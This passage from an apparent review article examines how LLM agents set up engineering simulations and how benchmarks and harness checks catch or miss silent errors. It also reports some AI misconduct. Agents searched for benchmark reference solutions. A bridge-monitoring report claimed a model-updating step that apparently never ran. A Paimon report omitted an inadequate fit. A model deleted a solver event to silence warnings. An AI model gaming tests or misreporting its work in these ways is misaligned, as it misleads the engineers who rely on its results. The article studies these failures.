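A reported number can also fail because nobody can reproduce it from the solver's output. *Does a completed simulation run mean a usable urban wind result* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in November with simulations of wind around buildings. Its benchmark, UrbanWind-AgentBench, contains 200 tasks, but the test used the 30 that had independent references. In a typical task, the agent compares cases that differ in one respect, such as ground roughness, but share the same wind speed, mesh and turbulence model.

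An agent can earn up to 60 points per task for structure and up to 40 for numerical results. The structural points are for readable files, a record of the commands it ran, raw solver output and a note on its conclusions. For the numerical points, a separate program usually recalculates the reported values from the raw output and compares them with a reference.

Qu and colleagues first gave DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash a simple loop in which it could run commands and read the results. The model scored at least 60 on 28 of the 30 tasks, but earned numerical points on only 6. They then ran the same model in a harness called WindPilot, which turns the request into a checklist, links each result to the run that produced it, and checks the files before the agent may submit. If those checks pass, a second call to the language model reviews the evidence. With WindPilot, the model earned numerical points on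 17 tasks, and it scored the full 100 on three, up from none.

WindPilot found 101 different errors, many of them in the records: 62 were missing or unreadable files, and 15 were reports that didn't match the raw data. In one task, the agent had to deliver wind velocities at 52 points for 20 moments but had kept data for only one moment. It exported the data again, and the task scored 90, compared with 30 under the simple loop.

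Some faults were in the physical setup. In a comparison of three cases with different heating, the files passed the automatic checks, but the reviewing model detected that the heat flow at the ground did not match the request. The agent corrected it and reran all three cases. The final score of 85 included 25 numerical points, all for raw data and values that could be recalculated. None were for agreement with the reference, so a run can earn numerical credit without being shown to match it.

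The 6 and 17 tasks with numerical credit may therefore include some wrong answers and leave out some right ones that could not be confirmed. WindPilot helped much less with the harder flow calculations. It raised the average score from 56.5 to 75.0 on the 13 tasks about inflow and boundary conditions, but only from 67.4 to 68.6 on the 16 that required a full flow simulation.

### Factory models that are mostly right

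*Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira, 2026) provides the best evidence that finished runs can usually be correct. Its simulator, SimuLean, represents a factory as a series of events, such as a part arriving or a machine breaking down. An agent builds a model mainly with ready-made commands for adding machines, connecting them and setting their properties. The developers have already tested the code behind those commands.

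The benchmark, published in November, has 18 tasks, ranging from a single machine to real production lines. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira compared each finished simulation model with a reference model, running each 100 times. For a model to be valid, its output and machine use had to agree with the reference within 5%, and its queue lengths and waiting times within 15%. Claude Opus 5.5 built a valid model in 93 of 108 attempts (86%) across two versions of the command interface, usually in about two minutes.

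On the version used for the main benchmark, Opus 5.5 produced 46 valid models in 54 attempts and Claude Sonnet 5.5 produced 43 in 54, for a total of 89 in 108. The agents used only SimuLean's own commands and wrote no code in 105 of the 108 attempts.

The agents made 243 attempts, including tests with parts of the interface removed. Six ran out of tokens, 207 produced valid models, and the other 30 produced models that ran normally but gave wrong answers. No model failed to build or stopped with an error. About 87% of the finished models were valid, compared with 42% for EasyFoam on FoamBench.

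Several things could explain the difference. The Claude models are stronger than DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the factory tasks are small, and a factory model needs no mesh or turbulence model. The study can't separate them. The tested commands may not be the main reason, because Opus 5.5 did at least as well writing ordinary Python code for six of the tasks. All 18 of those attempts were valid, compared with 15 of 18 in SimuLean.

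The 30 wrong models contained only five kinds of mistake.

| Mistake | Models | Flagged by later checks |
|---|---|---|
| Counted an operator as busy during a break | 15 | 15 |
| Doubled a demand that was already doubled | 9 | 0 |
| Used the wrong unit of time | 3 | 1 |
| Added a priority rule that nobody had asked for | 2 | 0 |
| Modelled a forklift's work differently from the request | 1 | 0 |

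The operator mistake made the operator appear busy 94% of the time instead of 88%, but the factory's output was still correct. All three invalid SimuLean attempts in the comparison with Python had this mistake. The Python task defined "busy" as working on a part, which probably helped the agent avoid the mistake.

### Why checks on a model miss a misread request

SimuLean builds every model and runs it briefly before accepting it. This step stopped none of the wrong models. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira then wrote eight checks on how a model behaves. One tests whether parts disappear, and another whether a worker is busy while the station they serve is stopped. A third uses Little's law:

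L = λW

L is the average number of parts in the factory, λ is the number that arrive per hour, and W is the average time each one spends there. If 20 parts arrive per hour and each stays for half an hour, the factory should hold 10 on average.

The checks flagged 16 of the 30 wrong models. The check on busy workers found all 15 operator mistakes, because a worker who is busy at a stopped station contradicts something else in the model. The sixteenth model used the wrong time unit, and a check flagged it only by chance, because the test run was too short for Little's law to hold.

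The other 14 models were internally consistent. In the doubled-demand task, the agents received a factory model that already included the increase and were told that demand had doubled. All nine attempts doubled it again. If parts should arrive at 20 per hour but the model has 40, and longer queues keep each part in the factory for 45 minutes (invented figures), the factory holds 30 parts. These numbers satisfy Little's law, so checking them against it would not reveal the error. Similarly, a force-balance check misses the bracket's wrong load because the forces balance under that load too.

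A check can find such an error only by comparing the model with the request. Even then, it might not be clear whether the doubled demand was an error, because the request was ambiguous and a person could have read it the same way. None of the agents asked for clarification, though a person could have.

The eight checks caught 16 of the 30 wrong models, but this rate is probably too optimistic because Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira wrote the checks after seeing the mistakes. The checks also flagged 21 of the 207 valid models. About 13% of the finished models were wrong before any checks, compared with 14 (7%) of the 200 that passed all eight.

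In another test, the researchers put 45 deliberate defects into correct models. The short run caught 4, the eight checks caught 11, and comparison with a reference model caught 32. However, an engineer who needs a new analysis seldom has a reference model.

When there is no reference, an implausible value can warn of an error if the agent acts on it. In *OSWorld-Science*, which includes 14 OpenFOAM tasks, the number of checks an agent made mattered less than whether it revised its reading of the set-up when a value was implausible. Two of the factory models had an output 60 times too low because the agent had read minutes as hours, which someone who knew the factory would probably have noticed. A stress of 80 MPa in steel is plausible, so it gives no such warning even if it is wrong.

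### What experts find in finished simulations

Automatic scoring can miss errors that nobody anticipated. For *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations*, Park, Chung and colleagues (2026) therefore had experts judge how serious each error was. Their system, Paimon, runs simulations of moving atoms. Most of the tests used OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, both from 2025.

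The experts classed errors as benign, silent or loud. Park and colleagues illustrate the classes with the time step, the interval between one calculated moment and the next. If the user asks for 2 femtoseconds, a step of 1 femtosecond is a benign error because it wastes computing time but gives a valid result. A step of 3 is silent because the simulation finishes with distorted physics, and a step of 10 is loud because the simulation crashes. The loud class also includes runs that finish with an obviously impossible result, so it is somewhat broader than errors that stop the run or produce a message.

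Park and colleagues ran Paimon 30 times from start to finish on one kind of problem, finding how fast lithium ions move through a battery liquid. They also gave a single GPT-5 agent the same instructions and tools.

| Outcome | Paimon | Single agent |
|---|---|---|
| No error, or only a benign one | 26 (4 benign) | 17 |
| Loud error | 0 | 1 |
| Silent error | 4 | 12 |

Paimon's silent error rate was 13%, but with only 30 runs the true rate could be from about 5% to 30%. The single agent's rate was 40%, though Park and colleagues did not try to optimize that setup. In both cases, nearly all the harmful errors were silent.

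Whether an error counts as benign or silent can depend on what the agent tells the user. The instructions required a longer simulation if the data did not fit a straight line well enough. In four runs the fit was just short of the limit, and Paimon reported the result anyway. In three of the reports, it said that the fit was inadequate and recommended a longer run, so the experts called the error benign. It left this out of the fourth report, so the experts called that error silent.

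Three experts also graded 50 scripts for the program that does the atomic calculations. They ran each simulation and agreed on how serious any errors were. All the scripts had correct syntax. The type of error depended on the task. All five graded scripts that the simplest version of the agent wrote for the lithium problem had a silent error. On a harder problem, in which copper atoms settle on a surface, five scripts from a version with the stronger GPT-5.4 had two loud errors and no silent ones.

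The silent errors were also very repetitive. Of 100 lithium scripts from the simplest version, 99 failed, and all 99 misused the same option, correcting for the drift of the lithium ions alone instead of the whole liquid. As with the doubled demand, running the agent again would usually have produced the same wrong answer.

### Whether the benchmarks are stricter than practice

These benchmarks may reject results that would be good enough for real work, as Xiao and colleagues argue about FlamePilot's score of 7 out of 16 on FoamBench. FoamBench compares the flow field with the reference point by point, so a small difference in the mesh or the position of a boundary can cause a large error. Xiao and colleagues inspected the results themselves, found the flows physically plausible, and judged some of FlamePilot's meshes better than the reference meshes.

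The argument has some merit. If two waves have the same height and frequency but one is a quarter of a cycle behind the other, an engineer who wanted the peak value or the frequency would consider them equivalent. FoamBench's measure, which divides the sum of the squared differences by the sum of the squared reference values, gives an error of 200%. Vortices behind a cylinder could differ in timing in the same way.

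Some runs are rejected more for problems with their records than for errors in the physics. The run that stopped after 145 iterations had met the solver's test for convergence, and many engineers would have accepted it if they did not need the remaining results. In another test by Yin and colleagues, a simulation reached its final time, but the program that checks for this missed the log entry because the line began with a space. One version of the agent reran the whole case without fixing this, so no one assessed the result.

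The reference can also be wrong. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira had Opus 5.5 rebuild a published model of a welding workshop from a written description. Three Python versions gave about 5.13 working days per finished product, 6% more than the published model's 4.84 and enough to fail a 5% limit. The researchers traced the difference to an error in the published model, which reserved the wrong crane during one step. After they corrected the model and the description, the results from nine models built by the agent were within 0.4% of the corrected one's.

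FoamBench is lenient in other respects. Its limit for success is an error of 10%, but the error is calculated from squared differences, so a field whose values are all too low by a fraction e has an error of e². A field that is 30% too low everywhere scores 9% and passes. The bracket stresses from the 40 kN load would also pass under this measure. They are all 20% too low, so the error is only 4%, but the failure probability calculated from them is wrong by a factor of about 34.

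The errors in FlamePilot's failed tasks were also well above the limit. A task gets one point for an error up to 10%, half a point for one up to 30%, and nothing above that. The average of 0.469 over 16 tasks means that seven got a full point, one got half a point and eight got nothing. In each of those eight, the typical difference was more than about 55% of the reference values. Some may be good results with a shifted pattern, but Xiao and colleagues do not give enough detail to show how many.

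ExtFoamBench partly answers the objection because many of its criteria concern quantities that engineers use, such as drag or mass flow. Still, only six of EasyFoam's results met the criteria, or nine with doubled tolerances. Yin and colleagues also tested their criteria on ten reference cases. All ten passed when rerun and when run with tighter solver settings, but all ten failed when the researchers introduced a physical error, such as reversed gravity or half the inlet speed.

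This test shows that the criteria detect large errors, but not that they accept every good solution, because all the accepted runs used the reference set-up. No independent engineer attempted the tasks, so a competent person's acceptance rate is unknown. Until someone measures it, the 6% is better evidence of a gap between finishing a run and matching the reference than of how many results an engineer could use.

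The objection is weakest for the factory models, because Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira set their limits so that a correct model would pass at least 95% of the time. It is also weak for structural reliability, since a 10% error in the bracket's stress changed its failure probability more than fourfold.

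## What describing the algorithm in the prompt changes

Many silent errors come from something the language model doesn't know, such as a sign convention or a material property. The usual remedy is to put the missing knowledge in the prompt, including a description of each algorithm the model can use. For the fatigue code in the bracket example, an invented entry might be:

- What it does: calculates the life in cycles from a stress range and an S–N curve.
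- What it needs: a stress range in MPa from a finite element run, and the environment, such as air or seawater.
- When to use it: whenever the load repeats.

The last line could prevent the planning error of stopping after the finite element run, and the second line could prevent the use of a wrong unit. An entry like this takes minutes to write and requires no training.

### How SHM-Agents describes its algorithms

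*SHM-Agents*, published in May 2026, describes a system that monitors the condition of bridges. The system stores a description of each specialised algorithm, including its function, input requirements, and example inputs and outputs. A planning agent's prompt contains details of the algorithms, the characteristics of the user's data, and examples of completed tasks. This agent writes a plan before anything runs. A second agent turns each step into a command for one of eight specialist agents, reads the result, and rewrites the command if it finds an error it can correct.

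In the demonstration, GPT-4o controlled the system for a cable-stayed bridge in China. The user asked for the fatigue damage from half an hour of traffic but supplied no traffic data. The plan had two steps:

1. The vehicle-load agent generates 1,800 seconds of traffic by sampling a model built earlier from measured vehicle weights. It saves the result under the name `V_load`.
2. The fatigue agent calculates the damage from `V_load`.

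The user did not ask for simulated traffic, so the planner had to infer that the fatigue algorithm needs a load history and that another algorithm can produce one. A list of input requirements is meant to help with this inference.

The paper describes each specialist agent in about a line. The fatigue agent, for instance, calculates damage "under long-term vehicle loads". The paper doesn't reproduce the prompts, so readers can't tell whether they mention S–N curves or the conditions under which an algorithm becomes unreliable. It also doesn't test how often a request reaches the right algorithm. Its evidence is ten sample dialogues. It reports accuracy above 95% with GPT-4o but doesn't give the number of tasks or define success.

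One dialogue has a questionable result. A user asked for the bridge's structural reliability. According to the paper, a full analysis should repair faulty sensor data, identify how the bridge vibrates, update the finite element model to match and then calculate the failure probability. The plan had only the last step, "using the updated finite element model". The final report gave β = 2.91 and repeated that the model had been updated. But the paper lists model updating among the functions its developers have yet to implement, so unless someone updated the model by hand, the report described a step that never happened.

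Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent System for Bridge Operation and Maintenance*, tested routing in a larger system using 3,492 instructions. They measured recall, the share of required actions that the system scheduled, which was 85.37% for simple tasks and 99.40% for composite ones. Recall doesn't penalise unnecessary actions, so these figures are not the share of correct plans. Luo and colleagues also object to adding expert knowledge to prompts "in a flat manner", because a list of facts leaves out how the facts depend on each other. They store the knowledge as a network of linked facts instead.

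### Which descriptions help

A longer description is not necessarily better. In *Simulation Code Generation for Fluid Systems using Large Language Models*, Stürmer, Knack and colleagues (2026) had ten language models write code that turns a description of a pipe network into a working simulation. The models wrote code for WNTR, a Python library for water networks, and in Modelica, a specialised modelling language. For WNTR, the prompts ranged from having no extra material to including the full source code, which is about 85,000 words long.

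Models did best when given about 6,000 words of code that the researchers had selected by hand. With a similar selection for Modelica, about 49% of the components written by the open-weight model GLM-5.1 ran at the first attempt, compared with 36% when it had the documentation. Some models did as well with no extra material as with the documentation, possibly because irrelevant text made the useful parts harder to find. But selecting the code requires knowing which functions the task needs, so the person who selects it has already done some of the planning.

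Worked examples help most with unfamiliar syntax. *Research and Prototyping Study of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Electromagnetic Simulations* (Piwonski and Hadžiefendić, 2025) describes a chatbot that simulates eddy currents, which a changing magnetic field induces in metal. The system prompt contains a task description, rules such as which libraries to use, and sample requests with the matching code. The finite element code is fixed, and the language model, originally Gemini 2.0 Flash, writes a list of conductor positions and calls one function. The model can also write code for extra plots in the solver's own language, which it had probably seen little of in training. It made numerous syntax errors in that language, mostly with curly brackets, until examples were added to the prompt. It then made far fewer, though the paper gives no counts.

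Examples did not protect against mistakes in the physics of a quantity they left out. The time-averaged magnetic energy density is

w = ν|B|²/4

where B is the magnetic flux density and ν is a material constant. Without further guidance, the language model might write 1/2 instead of 1/4, so the run would finish with every value doubled. Piwonski and Hadžiefendić avoided this by having the user state the factor in the request, along with two other constraints. A user who knows the factor can prevent the error this way, but the user who most needs help does not know it.

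In March 2026, the researchers tested newer Google models with the same system prompts. One request was for two rings of conductors, another for conductors filling a trapezoidal slot, and a third for a cable with pie-shaped segments. Each also called for a plot of the losses in certain conductors. The table shows how many completed runs had both the right layout and the right plot. A dash means the researchers did not score the model on that request because more than ten tries had produced no completed run.

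| Language model | Two rings | Trapezoidal slot | Segmented cable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 16 of 20 | 2 of 20 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 15 of 20 |

The table counts only completed runs, so all the failures in it are silent errors. Gemma placed both rings correctly every time but then plotted the losses in the wrong conductors. The same description was therefore enough for one model but did not help another.

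*False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026), a study of simulations in the open-source framework MOOSE, found that a language model followed a constraint more often when the prompt stated it as a requirement (such as an equation that the input "must use") than when the prompt gave the same information as background.

### Eighty attempts at a carbon-storage simulation

The most informative test of descriptions comes from Stanford. In November 2026, Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi (2026), in *Reliability by Architecture*, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to prepare simulations of underground CO₂ storage for GEOS, an open-source program for fluid flow and rock deformation. GEOS reads an input file that can contain about 275 types of element with nearly 3,000 attributes, and the permitted names change between releases. The researchers identify four ways in which a language model fails at this work:

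1. It writes something that the simulator can't accept, such as an obsolete attribute or a reference to an object that doesn't exist.
2. It combines parts that are each valid into a set-up that is physically inconsistent or differs from the request.
3. It damages working parts of the file while correcting an error.
4. It leaves an error that nobody detects because the simulation finishes.

During development, a language model rewrote a whole file to get rid of some warnings and removed the event that started the solver. The warnings disappeared, but the simulation ended without taking a single time step.

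Their harness assigns to ordinary code every job for which they could write a fixed rule.

| Stage | Language model | Fixed code |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the request | Extracts the geometry, fluids, controls and duration | Finds documentation and similar input files |
| Mesh and input file | Chooses how to build the geometry and writes the parts that no rule covers | Sizes the mesh, converts units, assigns materials to regions and corrects references |
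| Physical set-up | Extracts the requested values | Calculates initial pressures and well controls, and compares the file with the request |
| Repair | Proposes a local edit if no known correction applies | Applies known corrections, rejects edits that break other parts and limits retries |
| Results | Can write a summary | Runs GEOS and checks the physics and the agreement with the request |

Taverniers and colleagues tested what each part contributes on two flow problems, one with a plume of CO₂ rising through rock and the other with an injection well and a production well. They ran each problem ten times in each of four configurations, for a total of 80 attempts. The first configuration had only the request. The second added grounding, which is current documentation, similar input files and written construction instructions. The third added normalization, which is fixed code that corrects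 missing declarations, broken references and inconsistent regions. The fourth added synthesis, which is fixed code that calculates the initial state and the well controls.

An attempt counted as accepted if the simulation finished, passed the physics checks and matched the request, without human help. Repairs after a failed run were switched off.

| Configuration | Structurally valid input files | Plume accepted | Two wells accepted | Total accepted |
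|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request only | 5 of 20 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 |
| With grounding | 20 of 20 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 |
| With grounding and normalization | 20 of 20 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 |
| With grounding, normalization and synthesis | 20 of 20 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 20 of 20 |

With grounding, the files were valid, but none led to an accepted simulation. In the third configuration, all ten plume attempts had the wrong initial pressure and temperature. Nine of the ten two-well attempts broke the required relation between well pressure and rock pressure, and the tenth violated a pressure limit before the simulation started.

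The request had stated that the initial pressure must follow from the weight of the brine and that the injection pressure must stay below 1.2 times the initial pressure in the rock. Meeting the second requirement depends on calculating the initial pressure correctly. Suppose, with invented figures, that the brine has a density of 1,000 kg/m³ but the language model uses 1,100. At a depth of 2,500 m, it would calculate an initial pressure of 27.1 MPa instead of 24.6 MPa. If it then set the injection pressure 15% above its own figure to stay within the limit, the result would be 31.1 MPa, which is 26% above the true initial pressure and therefore over the limit.

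Sonnet 4.6 had to write down a pressure that depends on a detailed fluid model, apparently without a tool to calculate it, so the 0 of 20 result doesn't prove that it ignored its instructions. A fifth configuration, with grounding and a pressure calculator that Sonnet 4.6 could call, would have shown whether it needed a rule or just a calculator.

The study also didn't test fixed rules without grounding, so it can't show whether the documentation was still necessary once the rules were in place.

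A separate comparison ran 20 saved files from the grounded attempts with and without normalization, keeping synthesis switched on. Without normalization, 9 of the 20 were accepted, all of them plume files, while all 20 were accepted with it. Nine of the failed well files lacked a calculation of regional pressure that the synthesis code needed to set the well controls. These nine failures therefore reflect the harness's requirements as much as the language model's mistakes.

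With 20 successes in 20 attempts, the true acceptance rate could be as low as 84%. It could be even lower on new problems, because Taverniers and colleagues tested their rules on the same two problems they used to develop them.

### Why a description does not enforce anything

The argument for fixed rules is that a model can depart from the knowledge a prompt supplies. If the documentation lists the valid attributes, the model is more likely to write a valid one, but an invalid one can still reach the simulator unless code checks for it. Taverniers and colleagues write that the context "guides generation but does not enforce input requirements".

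In one example from development, the request was to inject 2 kg of CO₂ per second for 1,460 days and then monitor the site until day 3,650. Some of the generated files set a rate of 5 or 10 kg/s and never stopped the injection. At 10 kg/s until the last day, the total would be 12.5 times the amount requested. The request gave both the rate and the stopping time, so missing documentation did not cause the error. The simulations also passed the mass conservation check, since the stored CO₂ matched the amount injected. When the researchers instead used fixed code to write the schedule, all five runs followed it.

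Models also disregard clear instructions about how to structure code. Stürmer and colleagues told them not to put the functions inside a class, a common way of grouping code in Python, but many did. The planners that picked FORM for most structural reliability problems did so even though their prompt contained the correct selection rule.

An enforced rule, like the input validation in a tool server, covers only what it was written to check. Stürmer and colleagues required a coding agent to pass a test before it could stop, but the test checked only whether the code ran. With the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder-Next, the share of Modelica components that ran at the first attempt rose from 26% without the test to 85% with it, but no simulated value came within 5% of the reference in either case. This may be partly because the request called a component just a "valve" or a "pump", while the Modelica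 library has several kinds of each.

The GEOS harness also has loose rules. Its permeability check passes if at least one value in the file is within a factor of 12 of the requested value. This can catch a unit error but not a value assigned to the wrong layer. An equally loose rule for the bracket would accept any load between about 4 and 600 kN.

### Where prompting was enough

Some results seem to contradict the argument, because the prompt alone produced nearly perfect scores. The best example is the beam study by Liu and colleagues, in which no code checked Llama 3.3's scripts against the request. The researchers removed parts of the prompt one at a time and ran three more beam problems 500 times each.

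| Prompt | Overhanging beam, loads upwards | Overhanging beam, loads downwards | Beam fixed at one end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Without step-by-step reasoning | 100% | 99.8% | 78.4% |
| Without formatting rules | 93.6% | 97.0% | 55.6% |
| Without examples of individual functions | 2.6% | 29.6% | 62.3% |

The examples of individual functions mattered so much because they showed how to divide a beam into elements when a point load falls within a distributed load, and all three problems have loads that are close together or overlap. Nothing in the prompt resembled the beam fixed at one end, and the language model needed step-by-step reasoning to solve it reliably.

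Taverniers and colleagues found something similar in a side test with OpenFOAM. When simulating water released by a breaking dam, the model passed all 10 attempts without any fixed rules if the prompt included working template files. With a written description instead of templates, it passed 10% of the time. Adding fixed rules raised that to only 50% for smooth flow and 60% for turbulent flow. Good templates therefore helped more than the rules, although a pass required only valid files and physically possible water fractions.

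The advantage disappeared in a harder problem with heat flowing between five regions, which needs 56 consistent input files. The prompt contained a complete working case with the same layout, but the model produced only about 43 files per attempt, and none of the five attempts ran. When fixed code supplied the missing files, all five ran and passed the checks. Small chances of error add up over 56 files, as they do in a toolchain.

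Prompting seems to be enough when the task is a small change to an example in the prompt. Many tasks fit this description in work that repeats one type of analysis, such as checking many similar beams.

### A prompt that contains the algorithm itself

In *Can Large Language Models Find the Design Point?*, Jafari-Asl, Novák and colleagues (2026), from universities in Rostock, Brno and Dortmund, describe an algorithm that the language model then has to write. It searches for the most probable failure point, which FORM needs. If every variable is rescaled to a standard normal distribution, this is the point on the limit state closest to the origin, and its distance from the origin is β. The standard search, called HL-RF, moves from a point u to

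u_new = [(∇g·u − g(u)) / |∇g|²] ∇g

where the gradient ∇g points in the direction in which g rises fastest. Estimating the gradient for D variables takes D + 1 evaluations of g, and each evaluation could be a finite element run. Saving evaluations is therefore worthwhile.

The prompt contains the number of variables, an estimate of β, the value of g at the origin and a limit on the number of evaluations. It also gives the HL-RF formula, tells the language model to start the search at distance β instead of at the origin, and specifies when to stop. DeepSeek-V3 returns a Python program after a single query. Fixed code runs the program and accepts the point it finds if g is within 0.05 of zero. Otherwise, a conventional HL-RF search takes over.

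| Problem | Evaluations, best conventional search | Evaluations, generated program | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of two variables | 308 | 150 | 2.1 times |
| Two variables, several failure regions | 308 | 48 | 6.4 times |
| Two failure modes at once | 308 | 100 | 3.1 times |
| Sum of 50 variables | 5,772 | 200 | 28.9 times |

The generated programs found points as accurate as the conventional ones, or slightly better. The study is another case in which a prompt worked well, but the size of the reduction in evaluations is doubtful. In three of the four problems, the number of evaluations equals a limit that Jafari-Asl and colleagues set in advance, so the reduction depends on their choice of limit. They attribute the reduction to better starting points, but they also say that the conventional searches used the same ones. The conventional searches had a much stricter stopping rule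 and tried more starting points, which probably explains a good part of the difference.

The prompt also nearly gives away some of the answers. β is the distance the search is supposed to find, so an estimate of β is already an approximate answer. The prompt also lists the first axis and the diagonal as places to start. The closest failure point lies almost exactly on the first axis in the problem with several failure regions, and on the diagonal in the problem with 50 identical variables. An engineer with a new problem might have no good estimate of β, and the study does not test what happens when the estimate is wrong.

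A description can also be wrong. For 50 variables, the prompt's guideline is two starting points with four steps each, with a stated total of about 120 evaluations. At 51 evaluations per step, the total would be 408, twice the limit.

The acceptance rule rejects points that are not on the limit state, but it does not check that the point it accepts is the closest one. If the program stopped at a limit-state point at distance 4 from the origin when the closest was at 3, the rule would accept it, and FORM would give a failure probability of 1 in 32,000 instead of 1 in 740.

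A search can find the right point and still give the wrong probability. In the 50-variable problem, every search, conventional or generated, ended with β about 0.72 too high. Jafari-Asl and colleagues attribute this to numerical errors in the gradient. However, calculating directly from the problem's formula places the closest failure point about 3.6 from the origin, near where the searches ended, while the reference β from Monte Carlo simulation is 2.86. The discrepancy therefore comes mostly from FORM treating the failure boundary as flat, which makes the failure probability about 12 times too low. The prompt described the search well but did not address whether FORM suited the problem.

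### Descriptions, tools and fine-tuning

Developers can also give the language model a callable tool or fine-tune it. Neither serves the same purpose as describing the algorithm in the prompt, and neither enforces a requirement by itself.

| Measure | What it changes | What could still go wrong with the bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Description in the prompt | The text the language model reads | It still picks the fatigue curve for air |
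| Callable tool | What does the calculation | The tool calculates correctly from a load of 40 kN |
| Fine-tuning | The language model's internal weights | It makes the mistake less often, but still makes it |
| Enforced rule | What the harness will run or accept | A mistake that no rule covers |

A callable tool helps most when the model can identify the right step but can't carry it out accurately, as with the pressure in the rock. In the battery tests described earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 did better with live tools than with retrieved text alone. A tool can also enforce part of its own description, as the PLAXIS server does by making some inputs compulsory. EasyFoam's skills are only written descriptions, and most of its finished runs on FoamBench were still unacceptable.

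Fine-tuning makes sense when the same kind of decision comes up often enough to provide training examples. It has to be repeated for each new base model, while a description of the algorithm can be reused unchanged.

Enforcing the load on the bracket is harder than enforcing a list of allowed names. Code can check the load in the input file against the request only after something has extracted the number from the request. If a language model did that and misread 50 kN as 40 kN, the two numbers would agree and the check would pass. In *AutoSAM* (2026), a system that prepares input for a simulation code called SAM, the language model first writes the extracted values to a readable file, which an expert can check and correct before other tools turn it into solver input.

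## Repeated runs and models that check their own work

Rules like those in the GEOS harness catch only the mistakes that someone foresaw. A language model could in principle catch others by repeating an analysis and comparing the answers, or by writing tests for its own work. The best evidence on whether this works in finite element analysis comes from *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026), which reported in November on 15 models, including some of the strongest public ones, with five attempts at each of 17 tasks.

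### Seventeen tasks and fifteen models

The study tests whether a model can write finite element code rather than run a commercial package such as Abaqus. Its tasks are harder than those in the original FEM-Bench. They include updating the stress in a metal that has begun to deform permanently, computing how a thin plate bends, and modeling vibration, rubber-like materials and joints that tear open. The prompt describes the required function in detail, including the formulas and the order of inputs and outputs. A separate program runs the function on fixed inputs, and the attempt succeeds only if every result matches a reference.

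The model therefore never has to infer what the user wants. A one-sentence request for a bracket analysis is much easier to misinterpret, so the error rates here cover only part of what can go wrong in a toolchain.

In the first round, each model answered in a single pass, without running its code. Claude Fable 5.1 did best, with 74 of 85 attempts correct (87.1%). GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each reached 82.4%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash came last with 32.9%.

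Six of the models then worked as agents that could run code, read the output and revise. Hamdi and colleagues used two harnesses. Their own harness, SimpleAgent, allows only two actions, running Python and submitting. Its prompt includes an instruction to write and run tests, and it accepts a submission only if the latest run ended without an error. OpenHands, a general-purpose coding agent, also gives the model access to files, a command line and a web browser. In preliminary runs, some agents searched for the reference solutions, so the researchers moved OpenHands into a container without access to those files.

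### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An average success rate doesn't show whether a model always solves most tasks or sometimes solves all of them. The study therefore reports three measures. Pass@1 is the chance that one attempt succeeds, Pass@3 the chance that at least one of three succeeds, and Pass³ the chance that all three succeed. If c of the five attempts at a task succeeded, the estimates for that task are

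Pass@1 = c / 5

Pass@3 = 1 − C(5 − c, 3) / C(5, 3)

Pass³ = C(c, 3) / C(5, 3)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, or zero if a is smaller than b.

If a model succeeds in three of five attempts, its Pass@1 is 60%. There are ten ways to choose three of the five attempts. Only two attempts failed, so every group of three contains a success and Pass@3 is 100%. Only one group consists entirely of successes, so Pass³ is 10%.

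| Model and set-up | Pass@1 | Pass@3 | Pass³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, single pass | 87.1% | 93.5% | 79.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, single pass | 82.4% | 93.5% | 68.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, single pass | 78.8% | 90.6% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 5, SimpleAgent | 85.9% | 96.5% | 77.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenHands | 84.7% | 91.2% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, single pass | 54.1% | 70.6% | 38.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, SimpleAgent | 57.6% | 80.6% | 38.2% |

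Claude Opus 5 with SimpleAgent had a Pass@3 of 96.5% but a Pass³ of only 77.1%. It solved 13 of the 17 tasks in all five attempts and solved the other four one to three times each.

A high Pass@3 helps only if someone can tell which attempt is right. The benchmark has reference answers, but an engineer with a new problem usually doesn't. Suppose three runs of the bracket analysis give failure probabilities of 1 in 100, 1 in 3,300 and 1 in 3,300, and only the first is correct. Pass@3 counts this as a success, but an owner who trusts the majority would accept the bracket based on the wrong figure.

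Majority voting would not have helped Opus 5 either. Based on its results for each task, at least two of three attempts would be right 84.1% of the time, slightly less than the 85.9% for a single attempt. Voting helps on tasks that a model usually gets right, but Opus 5 failed more often than it succeeded on three of its four unreliable tasks.

Disagreement between runs is more useful as a warning. On each of those four tasks, Opus 5 was right at least once and wrong at least once, so comparing five runs would have revealed a problem. But when a model makes the same mistake every time, the runs agree, so comparing them doesn't reveal it. For example, nearly all of Paimon's lithium scripts misused the same option.

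Letting a model run its code helped overall, but not for every combination of model and task. SimpleAgent produced more successes than a single pass on 41 of the 102 combinations and fewer on 12. OpenHands produced more on 31 and fewer on 18, partly because 83 of its 510 runs hit a token or time limit. GPT-5.6 Luna became more likely to succeed at least once, but no more likely to succeed every time.

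### Six ways a self-check can fail

The agents submitted 926 programs in total, and 249 of them (27%) were wrong. All 249 had gone through some kind of check by the agent that wrote them. Hamdi and colleagues identified six kinds of failure in these checks, and one submission could have several:

- In 73.1% of the wrong submissions, the tests covered too few cases. GPT-5.6 Sol tested a 3D vibration program only on a cube aligned with the axes, and the program then failed on a distorted mesh.
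- In 70.3%, the agent relied on general properties that a wrong program can also have. GLM-5.2 trusted its vibration program because, among other things, the stiffness matrix was symmetric and the body responded correctly to rigid motion. It also failed on the distorted mesh.
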